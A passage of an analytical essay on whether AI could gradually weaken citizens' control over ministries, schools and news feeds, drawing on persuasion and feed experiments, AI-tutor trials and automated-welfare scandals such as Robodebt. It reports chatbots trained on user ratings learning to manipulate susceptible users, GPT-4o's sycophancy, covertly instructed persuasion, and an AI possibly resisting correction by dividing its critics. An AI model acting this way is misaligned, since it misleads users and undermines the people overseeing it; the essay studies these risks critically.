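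Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state suggests why governments might stop answering to voters. A defeated president leaves partly because soldiers, judges and officials would stop obeying one who stayed. If machines did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, there might be no one to enforce an election result. But this depends partly on which jobs AI takes, not only how many. It is just as reasonable to infer that a country could automate most of its economy and still keep its voters in charge, provided that people who respect election results continue to hold the few posts that enforce them.

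### What the falling labour share shows

Nobody has measured how far a real country's institutions could run without people. The closest familiar statistic is labour's share of income. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country.

Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of US output stayed close to 60% for over a century. That figure comes from a database that counts part of the earnings of self-employed people. Employees' share of gross domestic income is about ten percentage points lower, but it leaves those earnings out, so the gap doesn't show that workers have suddenly lost ground. When a plumber leaves her firm to work for herself, the employee share falls even if she does just as much work. Gross domestic income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, so heavy spending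 on short-lived AI chips can push the share down even if profits don't rise. The employee share has been falling, with interruptions, since about 1970, so AI cannot explain most of the decline.

Even a perfect measure of labour's share of income would be a poor guide to political influence. The engineers who run a country's power stations earn a tiny part of its income, but they could bring the country to a halt. A much larger group of workers whom employers can easily replace may have almost no leverage. Rising wages wouldn't prove that people are safe either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

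Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of output that goes to AI, as a category separate from labour and capital. The research on oil suggests a more directly political measure, the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxing what its citizens earn and spend. If that share fell sharply in several democracies, and their governments then became less responsive than those of similar countries where it had not fallen, this would support the claim about dependence much more strongly than labour's share of income can.

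## Can AI systems change the opinions that are meant to control them?

If a government stops needing its citizens' work and taxes, voting becomes their main way to influence it. Votes help only if citizens know roughly what the government is doing and can judge whether they like it, and they learn much of this from the news and at school. In the imaginary country, a claimant notices when the welfare ministry wrongly refuses a claim, because they lose money. Errors by the feed or the AI tutor can be harder to notice, because they can alter the knowledge and tastes that people would use to judge the feed, the tutor and the ministry.

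Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem. He argues that people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but that they experience a change in culture as a change in what they want. He has no data for this, and the claim is probably too strong, since older people often complain about cultural change. But most of these complaints come from people who grew up before the change, and fewer of those people are alive each year.

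A good civics teacher changes her pupils' opinions, so a changed opinion isn't in itself a sign of harm. The worry about AI therefore depends on how much these systems change what people think, and on whether anyone could tell harmful changes from educational ones.

### How a system rewarded for approval can gain by changing people

Suppose the platform stops targeting reading time and instead rewards the feed for each story a reader marks as worth reading. One reader gets ten stories a week. If they are careful reports, she marks six of them every week. If they are angry stories, she marks only four in the first week, but she gets used to them, and the number rises by half a story each week until it reaches nine.

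| Weeks | Total approvals, careful reports | Total approvals, angry stories |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 19 |
| 9 | 54 | 54 |
| 26 | 156 | 206.5 |

The system shows careful reports to some readers and angry stories to others, counts the approvals, and keeps whichever earned more. It keeps the careful reports if it compares the totals after a month, but the angry stories if it compares them after six months, because by then readers' tastes have changed and the angry stories get more approvals. This can happen without the system intending to manipulate anyone or having any information about readers' tastes.

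Judging a feed by its readers' satisfaction over a longer period is a sensible way to discourage misleading headlines, but it also gives the feed time to raise its ratings by changing what readers like. If the feed led some readers to prefer angry stories, a survey after six months would correctly find that they were more satisfied than the others.

The numbers are invented, but training on approval has produced something similar in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Some of the chatbots learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Because the users were played by language models,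 the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it would work on real people.

Ratings from real users have also caused problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the chatbot flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and that this had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

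### What people approve of when they talk to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that it was leading people astray. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

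One example is someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her to put the economy above nature when she would not do so herself, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not by itself count as harm. For example, a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off if she has GPS.

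A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A Claude model graded each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the chatbot had agreed too eagerly with what the user already believed, rather than making something up. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

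The researchers checked whether people liked these conversations by using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because someone who believes a false claim has no reason to mark the chatbot down for it. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, often because they came back to say they regretted it.

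Companies usually train chatbots on more than raw ratings. Many use a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed how often the chatbot did so. Training on this model would therefore have left the problem largely unchanged.

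These findings can't be used to estimate how many people a chatbot has harmed. The researchers saw single conversations but not what happened afterwards, and the data would not show harm to someone who never found out that she was misled. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less accommodating answer. The grading model came within one level of human graders in over 95% of cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Flagged conversations became more common among the rated ones during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or its users had changed.

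### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

Most of the flagged conversations were about private life. Persuasion about public policy matters more for control over institutions, and AI can clearly change people's minds about policy in a direct argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. One group of human persuaders was made up of elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did.

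The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with 12 when restricted. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, while professional fundraisers managed about 7.

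The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People rarely spend fifteen minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot unless they are paid to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips its arguments into ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of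 them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hints shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, the hints would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have moved it by 21 percentage points.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations and never raised it with 40% of the group, although the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. But the scarcity of hints explains only part of the result. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but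 they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

This is evidence against a common assumption about slow drift, that many nudges too small to notice must add up to a large change. Their effects may fade as fast as they build up. Suppose a chatbot shifted opinion by one point every eight weeks, and the shift faded by about 17% a month, the rate implied by the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. The total shift would level off at roughly three points. That could decide a close election, but it is far smaller than the shift needed to make a population want whatever its institutions provide.

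The experiment is less informative about the feed and the tutor. A feed chooses the topics and does not have to wait, as a chatbot does, for someone to mention money or work. The participants were all adults, but a pupil may be meeting a subject for the first time. The participants could also leave. Velez and colleagues found that the secretly persuaded group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that tried this would therefore risk losing customers, but a pupil who finds the tutor slanted cannot switch to another school system. The result is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly plant one opinion through its chatbot, but weaker evidence against the fear that a system could shape opinions by selecting, over many years, what people hear about.

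### What happens when researchers change the feed

Researchers can rearrange a real feed without the platform's help by asking users to install a browser extension. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American users of X. For a week, the extension lowered posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices in some users' feeds, and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as the change in Americans' feelings towards the other party over three years. Users did not measurably change how often they liked or reposted things.

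*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test and found smaller effects. It tried five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. Taken together, the rankings reduced dislike of the other party by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with opponents, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences. One ranking filled up to 15% of the feed with posts from credible news organisations, but the people who got it did not know more about the news. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to inform voters by changing the feed, though it is also some evidence against the idea that the feed determines what voters know.

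An eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky found that ranking posts by engagement amplified hostile and moralising political content (Northwestern University, 2026). According to a summary of the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, this ranking also made people worse at judging what other users considered acceptable. But their own opinions on political issues did not become detectably more extreme.

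All of these experiments changed the feeds of people who were already used to a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also studied people who had been reading X in chronological order, who made up 24% of their participants. After seven weeks with the algorithm switched on, these people's views on policy and current events had moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change.

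Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. This is a very mild kind of lock-in, since anyone could have unfollowed those accounts with one click. Still, it means that removing a system does not necessarily undo its influence, and that experiments which only switch a feed off can miss that influence.

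Experiments on individuals may also miss effects on a whole society. Stray and colleagues point out that politicians and journalists would start writing for a new feed if everyone had it, but they have no reason to do so for a few thousand volunteers. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulated return to chronological feeds left the online debate less divided into separate camps, a change that surveys of individual users would not detect. This is only a simulation, but it is a reason not to treat the small effects on individuals as an upper limit on the effects on society.

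### What AI tutors do to learning

A school can fail as a check on other institutions if its pupils never learn to think for themselves, even if it doesn't influence anyone's politics. Several randomised trials have tested whether AI helps or hinders pupils in learning to do this, and the results depended mostly on how the AI tutor was designed.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four mathematics sessions, some pupils practised with only their books and notes, some with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the one that gave hints raised them by 127%. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised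 without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had received hints scored about the same.

Good design removed the harm in this trial but did not produce extra learning. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done better in the exam than they had. An authority that assessed the tutors by practice marks or pupils' satisfaction would have judged both successful. The Estonian pupils who complained that their school app asks too many questions may have been objecting to the feature that protects their learning.

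Other trials found clear gains. Greg Kestin and colleagues (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025) had 194 Harvard physics students study one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time, but the trial covered only two lessons and tested them straight afterwards. Martín De Simone and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. The pupils' English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who were not in the programme, though some of that may be due to the extra hours of teaching rather than the AI.

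These trials measured performance in mathematics, physics and English, but not whether pupils became better at checking a minister's claim or whether the tutor's description of history affected their beliefs. There is far less evidence on the political effects of AI tutors than on those of feeds and chatbots, even though children are probably the easiest people to influence.

### Who is to judge, if the judge has changed?

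The gap between what institutions produce and what people want can close if either one changes. If the feed led citizens to want exactly the press, schools and benefits office they already had, the gap would disappear. Citizens would even pass the test of control that Chin and colleagues propose, because they would have goals and reliably achieve them. This outcome is clearly wrong in some way, but it is hard to explain why.

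A reader approved of four angry stories a week in January and nine in July. One way to judge this change is by her January preferences, when she favored careful reports and would have been dismayed by what she was going to become. This test would protect her from manipulation, but it would also rule out changes that come from education. A six-year-old who dislikes reading should not be able to veto becoming a man who loves it at thirty. The reader's January preferences had also been shaped by outside influences. Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that no "ground truth" of preference exists apart from social, state and market pressure. Institutions such as Frederick II's village schools shaped preferences before software existed.

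Asking the July reader is no better, because it favors whoever changed her most. Every approval rating taken afterward has this flaw. In the Claude study, people who had adopted a false belief were more satisfied than average.

A more promising approach is to ask people how they want to change. Someone may click on angry stories every evening and still wish she didn't want to. The Knight Institute essay suggests that the law could push users to think about such wishes, which philosophers call second-order preferences, and adjust their use of a technology to fit. This would work well for people who know they have a bad habit. But many people have no settled view of who they want to become, and a feed that can change their tastes within months might, over several years, also change which tastes they want to have.

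The philosopher John Christman looks instead at how a person came to have a preference. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he counts a desire as a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history. The July reader might be content with angry stories until someone shows her the table of approvals. This test does distinguish manipulation from teaching, since a good teacher can explain her methods to the class without making the lesson less effective. But the feed may also have changed the standards the July reader uses when she reflects, so she may see the table and not object.

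Factual beliefs are easier to judge than preferences. Whether a cleaner with a casual job can claim sickness benefit does not depend on what anyone prefers, so if most citizens get it wrong after asking their chatbots, something has failed. Accuracy is also one of the three criteria that Sharma and colleagues use. It matters to many political questions, because voters who are wrong about what a ministry does cannot steer it. But accuracy cannot settle how generous the benefit should be, and an official body with the power to declare citizens' values mistaken would threaten their control more than the feed does.

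Researchers have tried to build a standard like this into AI systems, without success so far. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define an AI's goal when the AI can influence the preferences it serves. All eight either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious to be useful.

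The Knight Institute essay argues that democracy probably does not need a perfect standard. Influence is not the same as control, and someone whose feed promotes conspiracy theories can still look elsewhere and find out that they are false. This is largely right about the present, and the small effects in the field experiments support it. But the essay was written before ChatGPT, and its argument depends on people having other sources that are not built on the same model.

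Researchers, too, can measure a system's influence only by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Gauthier and colleagues detected the effect of X's algorithm because a quarter of their participants had not been using it. If all of them had been using it, the researchers could only have tested switching it off, and they would have found no effect on opinions.

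## Would people notice the drift and correct it in time?

A claimant who has lost her benefit can tell that something is wrong without the comparison group that researchers need to measure an AI system's influence. She can complain, find others in the same position and vote. If institutions drift slowly, she will have several elections to vote in, and if the drift harms more people every year, she will also have more allies.

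### The case for optimism

Jedlička thinks that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's efforts to resist it. Feedback can amplify a change or dampen it, and Jedlička finds only the amplifying kind in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and his coauthors. In those scenarios, people who lose influence get worse institutions, which further reduce their influence, and nobody responds by going on strike or founding a party. Jedlička argues that an uninterrupted loss of influence is unlikely because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

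People act on what they believe about a technology. If the public blames AI for layoffs, politicians will feel pressure whether or not AI caused the layoffs. People who expect to lose control may also act early enough to keep it. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI changes how a society develops and governs it. He adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations of workers.

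The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI in different ways, and Jedlička expects them to keep diverging. These differences may be the best reason for optimism, because voters whose schools are getting worse could see better ones in a neighbouring country. They could also act before a system is well established, as South Korea's parliament did with AI textbooks.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging. Neither the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, nor the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s had much lasting effect. He admits that today's protests are too small to halt AI, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that societies which escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. He also doesn't really answer the argument that people lose leverage once institutions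 stop needing them. He notes that Kulveit and his coauthors expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolution, but gives little reason to think they are wrong. Both sides could accept that people will object, but they disagree about whether objecting will still work.

### What people resisted in 2026

People objected to AI in 2026, sometimes successfully. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Nine days later, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

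Neither campaign changes what AI does inside schools or ministries. Rejecting a data centre may protect a town's water, but a welfare ministry can run its software from another town. A court order against future models would leave today's models in use. Resistance can also provoke a backlash. The Associated Press reported that in September, chatbot subscribers sued several AI companies whose leaders had supported a slowdown, calling this an illegal agreement among competitors. Jedlička expects more such conflict, with people who earn their living from AI defending it against people who have lost their livelihoods.

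The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which Jedlička also mentions, is a closer precedent because it concerned AI in the media. The writers won limits on how studios may use AI in scripts. But they won by withholding work the studios needed, which a benefits claimant cannot do.

### How people could get stuck with a system they dislike

Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes a society run by AI systems that pursue proxies, but says little about why people couldn't simply stop using them. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) suggests five mechanisms that could lead to lock-in even after some people have noticed the harm.

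The same competition that leads operators to drop human checks puts anyone who acts alone at a disadvantage. If the welfare minister in the imaginary country brings back caseworkers, the cost per case rises before the next election, while the fairer decisions don't show up in any statistic. The minister, the school authority and the platform might all prefer everyone to slow down, but none of them can make that happen by going first.

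People who profit from a system will also defend it. Clarke points out that Facebook knew what problems false stories had caused in the 2016 election, yet spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules. The owner of the imaginary platform could lobby too, and ministers who depend on the feed to reach voters would have a reason to listen.

It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong. Test scores might be up, claims might cost less to process and people might spend more time reading the news. A critic who feels that public life has got worse would have no figure to set against these, and might even be mistaken. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that a biased policing algorithm which reduces crime cheaply could be better than police officers with biases of their own. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the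 algorithm now could entrench it, making it harder to remove when more was at stake.

Dependency makes stopping harder still. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that electricity was making the future worse. People would probably adjust the grid and look for faults in the research, but they wouldn't give up electricity. A ministry that had dismissed its caseworkers would find it similarly hard to give up AI, as would a school authority whose younger teachers had never planned a lesson without the AI tutor.

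Finally, the AI systems may hinder correction. They could do this unintentionally, by improving the figures people use to judge them or by changing people's opinions, though experiments on feeds and hidden persuasion have so far found mostly small effects. A more general AI might resist correction deliberately, for example by dividing its critics. Clarke considers this less likely if each system has a narrow task and a short time horizon. For example, a benefits system whose only goal is to close today's cases would gain nothing by campaigning against next year's reform.

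Clarke finds historical precedents for all five mechanisms but calls them far from decisive. Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand the closest. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, partly because a tribe without guns risked defeat by its neighbours. The trade made the tribes better off at first, but once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 the Māori had lost much of their say over the country's future to the British.

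### Does lock-in require an AI that seeks power?

A critic on the same forum accepts that these mechanisms exist but denies that they lead to permanent catastrophe unless some AI seeks power. The critic argues that a society can be unable to give up AI and still be able to fix its faults. A country that can't do without its benefits system can still repair it, as YouTube repaired its recommendations. Short-term incentives and honest disagreement delay repairs, but the critic sees no reason for these obstacles to be much worse in several hundred years than they are now. If company bosses capture the regulators, the critic blames the bosses and says that technical work on making AI follow its operators' intentions wouldn't solve the problem. The remaining obstacle is AI systems that oppose correction, which the critic counts as a form of power-seeking.

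Clarke's precedents partly support the critic. The British wanted land, so even the closest precedent for a slow loss of control involved a party seeking power. Clarke's example of dependency is the move from foraging to farming, which may have made people less healthy, although archaeologists dispute the evidence from skeletons. Farming populations soon became too large to return to foraging. Their descendants improved farming enormously, much as the critic would predict, but this took thousands of years.

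The critic is probably right about permanent catastrophe, but a loss can be serious without being permanent or catastrophic. Voters could, for example, go fifty years with no say over their schools and welfare office. The argument also assumes that people will still be able to find and fix faults, an ability that drift could weaken. If a ministry stops answering to voters, welfare claimants are no better off when the cause is capture by a company's owner rather than the company's software.

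Another participant in the debate suggested that market selection could produce something like power-seeking without any AI planning it. If AI systems that deceive people to gain influence also earn more money, businesses will keep them and discard the others. A ministry could make a similar choice by accident if it replaces software whenever doing so is easy. After a few rounds, it will be left with systems so entangled with everything else that nobody dares to replace them.

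### Three automated decisions that went wrong

Governments have already had to correct harmful automated decisions, and how long they took is better evidence than a forum debate.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Exam grades, England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Spread a person's income evenly over the period worked and claim back any apparent overpayment | Reclaim a whole year's benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share | Fit each school's grades to its past results |
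| People harmed | About 433,000 | Roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Pupils behind about 39% of A-level grades |
| Who raised the alarm | Government lawyers, a tribunal, recipients and the press | A parents' lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and MPs | An MPs' committee, then the pupils |
| Time to correction | Nearly three years after the public outcry | About five years after the lawyer's first complaints | Four days after the results |
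| What forced it | Test cases and advice from the Solicitor-General | Pressure from press and parliament, and a change of mind by the highest administrative court | Protests, angry MPs, threatened lawsuits and a reversal in Scotland |

Robodebt was an attempt to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a longer period, which the software divided evenly. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would average her income over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, apply that figure to the fortnights for which she had correctly declared nothing, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

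Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Robodebt covered 866,857 cases, and recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Only about 40% of people in the pilots had made contact, so the department could expect to raise debts against most people by default. The department deliberately left the responsible team's telephone number out of its letters.

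In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Shortly before Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was by then under heavy public criticism, but it continued until November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more.

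Many recipients won their cases, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected the robodebt scheme's use of income averaging, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt and left the rule in place. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), a government solicitor thought she had a "very good" chance of winning, and the department recalculated her debt instead of letting the court rule on the scheme.

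In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the department running the scheme that averaging alone was not a proper legal basis for claiming a debt. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the department didn't pass this advice on to the social services department for six weeks. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato established for the first time that the scheme was unlawful.

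The aftermath has lasted longer than the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people the Royal Commission had referred, appeared in March. In June, Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million. The last victims should be paid in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

The Dutch tax office could demand that parents repay tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefits over a missing receipt. The software that selected claims for checking used nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful in 2020. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began complaining in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman and one of the tax office's own lawyers called for compensation. But the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October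 2019. The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) blamed ministers, the tax office, the courts and parliament, which had passed the law behind the rule. The government resigned a month later.

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in every subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, ignored the estimates except in small classes. Its model used each school's past results, adjusted for the earlier exam marks of that year's pupils, to calculate how many of each grade the school should get, and gave out the grades in rank order. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never had a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one.

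MPs on the education committee warned in July that the system might be unfair. On 13 August, pupils learned that the model had put about 39% of A-level grades below their teachers' estimates. They protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government agreed to give them the teachers' grade wherever it was higher. But teachers had been generous, so the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% the year before to about 38%. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) concluded that any grading model would have found it extremely hard to win the public's trust.

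### Why England took days and Australia took years

English pupils all got their results on the same morning, and everyone could read in the news how many grades the model had lowered. But Robodebt's victims got their letters separately over several years, so each could easily assume the mistake was their own.

But publicity alone was not enough. The Royal Commission thought it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that Robodebt was unfair and probably illegal. Its victims, however, were scattered, and ministers had spent years talking about welfare cheats. The minister in charge, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media, and the Commission found that this discouraged criticism. The pupils, by contrast, had the support of parents, teachers and headteachers, many of them in constituencies that the governing party wanted to keep.

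The English government also had a fallback in the grades teachers had already given every pupil, so it could abandon the model over a weekend. Australia still had officials who knew how to check a file properly, but they had been checking only about 20,000 a year, and the government was counting on savings of A$1.7 billion from its package of welfare measures. Ending Robodebt meant giving up most of that money and repaying what it had already collected. England had every advantage, so these cases can't show which mattered most, but I would not expect a government to act in four days if doing so would leave its budget short.

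In the imaginary country, most drift would look more like Robodebt than like the exam results. The ministry refuses claims one at a time. Weak teaching by the AI tutor might not show until pupils are adults. The feed sends no letters, and readers can't compare what they know with what a better feed would have taught them. Clarke points out that a sudden failure gets people's attention but may leave no time to respond, while the warning signs of a slow one may never appear or may be ignored.

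These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. All three systems were simple enough for a lawyer to demonstrate the error on paper, which she could not do with a language model's refusal. People still ran the courts, newspapers and legal aid offices that forced the changes. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal were not pure drift either, because ministers wanted to be tough on fraud and some officials hid what they knew. Inquiries also miss the failures that nobody discovered and those that officials fixed quickly.

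### How lost skills make mistakes harder to reverse

England could fall back on its teachers because they still knew how to grade pupils. If software had set every grade for twenty years, the government could have withdrawn it just as quickly but would have had nothing to put in its place. Loss of skill can make a reversible mistake irreversible without anyone intending it. Once a ministry has stopped training caseworkers and the experienced ones have retired, the remaining staff can't tell a bad decision from a good one, and only the supplier can repair the system.

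Individuals can lose skills quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

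Some skills last better than others. In the simulator study *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots could still fly by hand fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. If caseworkers are similar, they may remember how to fill in the forms long after they have lost the judgement to decide a difficult claim.

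An organisation may not notice that its staff are losing skills. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that used software to keep track of fixed assets such as buildings and machines. The accountants' understanding of the work faded, but neither they nor their managers recognised this until the firm stopped using the software. The study covers one firm and one task, and there is much less evidence about whole ministries.

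Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, extends the idea to government as a whole. In his account, visible crises keep drawing experts away from long-term work until an institution's capacity falls below a threshold. Rebuilding that capacity would then mean taking money from crisis response and from AI systems that seem to work well, so no institution does it. His simulation reaches this point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures are not forecasts, because the result comes from the model's assumptions rather than from data on real governments.

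A simpler calculation suggests that the point of no return could come later, at least for a single ministry, and only when nobody is left who can teach the job. Suppose the ministry has 1,000 caseworkers, stops hiring, and loses a tenth of those who remain each year. After ten years it has 349, and after thirty it has 42. If one experienced caseworker can train two newcomers in two years, the number of trained staff can triple every two years. Ignoring further departures, the ministry could get back to 1,000 in two years if it started from 349, and in six if it started from 42.

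But the calculation holds only if the people who stay keep their skills. If all 349 have spent ten years approving the software's decisions, perhaps none of them can still teach a newcomer to decide a claim without it. The number of people who still decide claims themselves therefore matters more than the number employed.

An institution can also hire from outside, as Klarna did, but only while other employers are still training people. If every ministry, insurer and bank automates similar work in the same decade, there will be nobody to hire. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that senior officials at Australia's welfare agency spend time serving the public themselves, and that the government consider setting up a college to train the agency's staff. Both are much easier to arrange while the agency still employs people who know the work.

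## If every AI system were well aligned, would the problem remain?

A ministry that has kept its caseworkers can repair or abandon a faulty AI system. Many AI researchers would rather prevent such faults by building systems that reliably do what the people they serve want. Voters could still lose control, depending on whom the systems serve.

### Aligned to whom?

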